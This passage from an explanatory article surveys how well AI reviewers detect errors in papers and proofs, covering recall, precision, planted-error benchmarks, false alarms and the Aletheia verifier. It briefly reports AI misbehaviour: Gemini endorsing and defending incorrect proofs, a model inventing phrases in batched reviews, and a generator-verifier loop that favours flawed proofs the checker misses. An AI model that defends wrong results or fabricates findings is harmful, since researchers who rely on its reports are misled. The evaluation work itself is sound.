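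Authors also can't notice an error that the tool missed. Suppose a paper's main theorem is false, and the tool corrects a dozen typos and praises the argument. The author will probably rate the feedback as helpful, and the review will count as a success in the survey.

The 11.6% amounts to about 14 of the 124 respondents, which Jayaram and colleagues consider a high number because STOC referees rarely check whole proofs. It also isn't a detection rate, because nobody knows how many respondents had such a gap in their paper. The tool may have found every gap or missed most of them.

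Google repeated the programme in January 2026 for ICML, a much larger machine-learning conference, and reviewed about 4,500 papers. The two published accounts of its survey disagree on how many respondents found the feedback helpful. Jayaram, Cohen-Addad and colleagues report in *Retrospective on PAT x ICML 2026 AI Paper Assistant Program* that 73.3% of 869 responses rated it "very" or "mostly" helpful. Google's later paper on the tool gives 90.7% of 733 responses. Dropping some responses cannot explain the difference, because the later paper's figures imply more favourable responses (about 665) than the earlier one's (about 637). Neither account mentions the discrepancy, so the STOC percentages are best read as rough figures too.

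### Recall and precision

Mohnblatt's two questions correspond to two standard measures. Recall is the share of the real errors that a reviewer finds, and precision is the share of the reviewer's objections that are right. Suppose a set of papers contains 10 errors, and a model raises 20 objections, of which 8 identify real errors and 12 are mistaken. Its recall is 8 out of 10, or 80%, and its precision is 8 out of 20, or 40%. In symbols,

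$$\text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP},$$

where $TP$ is the number of real errors found (8), $FN$ the number missed (2), and $FP$ the number of false alarms (12).

It is easy to raise either precision or recall at the expense of the other. A reviewer who objects to every line of every proof has perfect recall but is useless, so a high recall figure means little unless we also know how many false alarms came with it. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) makes the trade-off adjustable by running a checker $k$ times and rejecting a proof if any run reports an error. Increasing $k$ tends to raise recall and lower precision.

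### Tests with known errors

SPOT, a 2025 benchmark, was an early attempt to measure how reliably AI finds real mistakes in papers. It contains 83 published papers with 91 errors that their authors had acknowledged, and the best model at the time found about a fifth of the errors. Jayaram and colleagues later used the benchmark's mathematics and computer science papers with errors in equations or proofs, a subset of 26 papers with 29 errors. A single call to Gemini 3.1 Pro found 55.2% of these errors, and PAT, using the same model, found 89.7%.

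PAT uses far more computing power than a single call. It divides a paper into thematic segments, assigns a separate agent to each, and gives the harder segments more effort. It then merges the reports, and it uses web search to catch invented theorems and references. The single call accepted a false claim in a paper on dual Banach spaces, while PAT constructed a counterexample that invalidated the paper's main theorem.

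The progress since 2025 is real, but its size is uncertain. Jayaram and colleagues used a more lenient grading method than SPOT's creators, and they report no false-alarm rate. The errors were already public, so some of the corrections could have been in a model's training data. Jayaram and colleagues infer that if arXiv, the main preprint server for mathematics and physics, had run a single model call on each submission, more than half of the errors in these papers would have come to light beforehand. That is true only if each paper's authors had recognised the real error among the model's other objections.

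#### Planted errors

Three newer studies avoid the problem of public answers by planting fresh errors in papers. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) used papers from eight fields, including computational complexity, mathematics and genomics. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) planted 357 errors, at three levels of severity, in 15 astrophysics and 15 machine-learning papers. It also gave each system clean copies of the papers to see what the system would object to.

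| Test | Papers | Best recall | Worst recall | Best system's objections judged false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Litvak | 10 | 71% | 30% | Not measured |
| Nguyen and colleagues | 24 | 71.6% | 12.3% | Not measured |
| Zubeldia and colleagues, astrophysics | 15 | 70.6% | 1.1% | 2.8% |
| Zubeldia and colleagues, machine learning | 15 | 81.1% | 1.7% | 13% |

The best systems found 70% to 81% of the planted errors, so they are clearly useful but still miss many. The closeness of the top scores means little, because whoever plants the errors decides how hard they are to find. Litvak discarded a first set because the models found nearly all the errors, then made the errors subtler.

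The prompt made a large difference in some of these tests. Zubeldia and colleagues gave three leading models either one sentence asking for a referee report or 978 lines of detailed instructions. On the astrophysics papers, the long prompt raised Gemini 3.1 Pro from 11.9% to 37.3% and Claude Opus 4.7 from 36.7% to 53.3%, but GPT-5.5 only from 60.5% to 61.3%. For errors in mathematics alone, Gemini went from 2.4% to 45.2%. These results support Woodruff and colleagues' view that a standard prompt tends to produce superficial reviews, at least for Gemini models. They do not show whether the prompt Woodruff and colleagues used, with its rounds of self-criticism, is a good one.

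The choice of test matters about as much. Gemini 3.1 Pro found more than half of the proof errors from SPOT in a single call, 42 of Litvak's 100 errors, and, with only the one-sentence prompt, about one in nine of the errors in the machine-learning papers. A single recall figure for "AI review" therefore mostly reflects the choice of model, prompt and errors.

Nguyen and colleagues come closest to testing for the kind of mistake in the SNARG preprint, where a definition and a construction did not match. Their best system, OpenAIReview running on GPT-5.5, reads a paper one passage at a time and keeps a running summary of definitions, assumptions and claims, so that it can detect conflicts between passages. It found 70% of the planted errors in reasoning, compared with 60% for a single call to the same model. However, every score in that category is a multiple of ten per cent, which suggests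 that the sample contained only about ten errors.

Using several different models helps more than running one model repeatedly. Together, the six models that Nguyen and colleagues tested found 83.3% of the errors, and Litvak's systems found 93 of 100. When Litvak ran the same models three times, the extra runs found no additional errors. A model that misses an error once may nearly always miss it, in which case thirty runs are not much better than one.

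All seven errors that every system missed in Litvak's test were omissions. In one paper, Litvak had deleted the statements about preregistration and about reporting all measures, and no system flagged that they were missing. Missing steps are also a common fault in proofs, but nobody has shown that the result from psychology also holds in mathematics.

#### Errors that people really made

Planted errors may differ from natural ones. Nguyen and colleagues checked 40 of their planted errors by hand and judged 33 to be valid errors, five ambiguous and two not errors. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which introduces a benchmark of issues in research mathematics, adds the criticism that planting can produce odd mistakes that would not arise in practice. It also notes that models tend to confuse important errors with harmless typos, since both may involve only a couple of symbols.

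Barkallah and colleagues therefore collected 100 mathematics papers from arXiv with 109 errors that their authors had later corrected. In their method, a model rewrites each proof as small modules, each with its own premises, conclusion and argument. The model then checks the modules one at a time, including whether the proof has established a lemma's premises before relying on the lemma. The method found considerably more of the errors in these papers than a model reading the whole proof at once. This kind of check is well suited to the SNARG gap, since the security proof relied on a property that the construction did not have.

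A model that solves problems well may still be poor at checking solutions. Barkallah and colleagues cite earlier work in which Gemini Deep Think, despite its gold-medal score, was only 50% accurate at grading Olympiad proofs.

The most discouraging result comes from *Can AI Refute Economic Theory?* (2026), which describes experiments with flawed economic theory papers. The models followed a criticism well once a person had pointed it out but "did not, on their own, decide that some results in the paper were incorrect". Gemini did worst, at first endorsing and defending incorrect proofs. The paper concludes that asking a model whether a result is correct will probably not reveal a deep error unless a person already suspects where it is. If nobody told the model where to look, as Google's account implies, the SNARG review is a counterexample, though it may be an exception.

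Other cases show that a clean report can be weak evidence that a paper is correct. Liu describes an AI-assisted proof of a conjecture about two bases in representation theory. An AI checker called OSVerify found a major error, which GPT-6 Pro repaired. Three further reviews by ChatGPT and Codex found nothing wrong, but OSVerify found another error that broke the proof. OSVerify also found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven preprints that OpenAI had released after an internal review. Experts confirmed the mistakes, though the main conclusions survived. Like the SNARG case, these are selected successes, so they can't be used to estimate OSVerify's success rate either.

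### False alarms

Most tests don't answer Mohnblatt's second question because false alarms are laborious to count. When a model objects to a passage that nobody altered, an expert has to decide whether the objection is right. In Litvak's test, GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on ten papers and found 71 planted errors, but nobody knows how many of the other comments were correct. SPOT's precision figures have a similar weakness because, as *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026) explains, the benchmark counts every objection that matches no known error as false, even if the objection is true.

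Zubeldia and colleagues did try to judge the objections to clean papers. For most systems, fewer than 10% were clearly false. Objections to the mathematics were false much more often. Across the leading systems, 30% of them were false for the astrophysics papers and 67% for the machine-learning papers, compared with 3% of objections about general issues. The mathematics figures are the relevant ones for a paper that consists mainly of proofs.

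These figures are uncertain too. AI models judged many of the objections, and the mathematical ones went through the algebra-checking module of Skepthical. Zubeldia and colleagues built Skepthical and included it among the reviewing systems they compared. The longest paper had 20 pages, less than half the length of Guan and Yogev's revised preprint, and many of the planted mathematical errors were simple ones, such as a flipped sign or a missing factor. Reviews of cryptographic reductions could produce more or fewer false alarms.

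AI models can be very unreliable when asked for a verdict on a whole paper. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026), three openly available models read published articles in full and reported "clear errors" in most of them. One of them, Gemma 3 27B, did so for almost every article. A verdict that nearly every paper receives doesn't help readers find the bad ones, even though many published articles do contain errors.

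Reviewing many papers at once can also cause false alarms. Parekh, Pendyala Ravinder and colleagues (2026), in *When Auditors Fabricate*, planted crude errors in academic papers and asked Gemini 3.0 Pro to find them. It found half of the errors when given one paper at a time, but only 2.8% when given large batches. With large batches, it also reported absurd phrases, such as "telepathic squirrel", that were in none of the documents.

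Even a fairly accurate reviewer will raise mostly false alarms if fatal errors are rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 preprints have a fatal error, and a model detects 80% of these but also reports a fatal error in 10% of the sound papers. It raises 40 correct alarms and 95 false ones, so fewer than a third are right. If 500 of the 1,000 preprints had a fatal error, the same model would raise 400 correct alarms and 50 false ones, and almost 90% would be right. Precision, the share of alarms that are right, can therefore be much higher on a test set where many papers have planted errors than on ordinary submissions.

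This is why the expert check was so important in the SNARG case. Before Jain and Jin looked at the critique, readers who knew only that a model had reported a fatal flaw had good reason to doubt it.

### What Aletheia's verifier let through

The largest public record of an AI checking research-level mathematics is in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026). The team ran Aletheia on 700 problems listed as open in a database of Paul Erdős's questions. Aletheia's Verifier passed 212 answers as potentially correct, and mathematicians then graded them. They could not give a definite grade to 12, for instance because the question was open-ended. Of the other 200, 137 (68.5%) were fundamentally flawed and 63 (31.5%) were technically correct, but only 13 (6.5%) correctly answered the question Erdős had meant to ask.

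The 50 answers that were correct but missed the point solved a misread version of the problem, often a trivial one. Aletheia did not know the database's conventions and confused different legitimate meanings of a term. Of the 13 good answers, Feng and colleagues at one point counted nine as new solutions, but more searching and advice from outside experts reduced that to four. The other nine of the 13 were already in the literature, and Aletheia had either found them there or worked them out again.

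The Verifier was a useful filter because the team could not have graded answers to all 700 problems. But it did poorly at assessing correctness, since more than two thirds of the gradable answers it passed were wrong.

One likely reason is that the Generator keeps trying until the Verifier accepts something. Suppose a verifier rejects 95% of wrong proofs, which would be good, and the generator may make ten attempts at a problem it cannot solve. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one wrong proof gets through is

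$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 40\%.$$

The loop selects for proofs with errors the Verifier can't detect. Since both subagents use the same model, the Generator may also be prone to the mistakes the Verifier tends to miss. And the system probably couldn't solve most of these problems, so many more wrong proofs than right ones reached the Verifier.

Feng and colleagues do not report how many wrong proofs the Verifier rejected, or whether any of the answers it held back were correct, so their figures don't allow a full assessment of it. The human graders did not always agree. Of the five mathematicians who graded one answer, four accepted it and the fifth found a key step too vague. They still disagreed after discussing it.

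The 68.5% figure comes from 137 wrong proofs that the Verifier accepted. It doesn't measure how many of the errors an AI reviewer reports in human papers are false alarms, in which the reviewer rejects a correct proof. The material also differs, because Aletheia produced answers to hundreds of open problems, most of which it couldn't solve, while cryptographers usually post a proof after months of work and believe it to be right. The result is still a reason not to treat an AI reviewer's approval as evidence that a proof is correct, especially if an AI also wrote the proof.

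### Checking as the bottleneck

Feng and colleagues found that the slowest part of the project was working out whether an answer was new and addressed the intended question. They object to saying that AI is "accelerating science" based only on the successes, without counting the time people spend checking the failures.

Woodruff and colleagues end their paper by warning that as AI makes technical papers much easier to write, the bottleneck in research will move from producing ideas to verifying them. They argue that human peer review is not equipped for the volume and propose using AI for reviewing too. They say the SNARG case "proves" that models can already find subtle flaws in advanced proofs when the prompt is rigorous enough. One case does prove that this is possible, but a conference sorting thousands of submissions would also need to know the models' recall and precision, and the tests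 so far suggest that both vary a great deal.

According to *K2-Horizon*, yearly submissions to arXiv grew by 53% between 2022 and 2025, to 284,486, and submissions from January to September 2026 were another 30% higher than a year earlier. ICML's submissions doubled in a year, from 12,107 to 24,371.

Human review is a modest standard to beat. In a 2021 experiment at NeurIPS, another machine-learning conference, two independent committees reached different decisions on 23% of the papers they both considered. Had they accepted papers at random at the same rate, they would have disagreed on 35%. Small errors also get into very selective journals. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) describes an AI audit of 50 theorems from the Annals, one of the most prestigious journals in mathematics. The audit found that seven papers had left out an assumption,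 usually a trivial one, without which the theorem was false. In another eleven cases, the mistake was in the dataset's own formal version of the theorem.

So far, conferences have mostly used AI review to supplement human review. STOC and ICML gave the feedback only to authors, but AAAI, a large AI conference, produced a clearly labelled AI review for every submission to the main track of its 2026 meeting. Pangram, an AI-detection company, estimated that 21% of the reviews for ICLR 2026 were written entirely by AI, against the conference's rules. Litvak notes that the American Economic Association and the Econometric Society have announced that they will add assessments from Refine.ink, a commercial AI reviewer, to their journals' submission process. In Litvak's test, Refine.ink found 57 of the 100 errors at about $50 per paper, while GPT-5.5 found up to 71 for about 30 cents. But Refine.ink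 also found the most errors that all the other systems missed.

Jayaram and colleagues suggest that arXiv could offer automatic error reports, or that a new archive could host only papers that an AI agent has vetted. They also warn that human referees may end up spending their time checking an AI's criticisms instead of the paper. Nguyen and colleagues' comparison of AI and human reviews suggests a way to divide the work that would limit this risk. Humans made most of the comments about novelty and the paper as a whole, while the AI systems concentrated on claims, experiments and technical details. The two groups also often commented on different paragraphs.

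Even when checking is easier, readers must still decide whose check to believe. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026) contrasts two announcements by OpenAI. In May 2026, the company announced that a model had disproved a conjecture of Erdős about distances between points in the plane. A group of mathematicians including Noga Alon and Timothy Gowers posted a shorter, human-verified version of the disproof the same day. In August, OpenAI published results on ten more problems, and some people in the public discussion decided who was right by asking language models.
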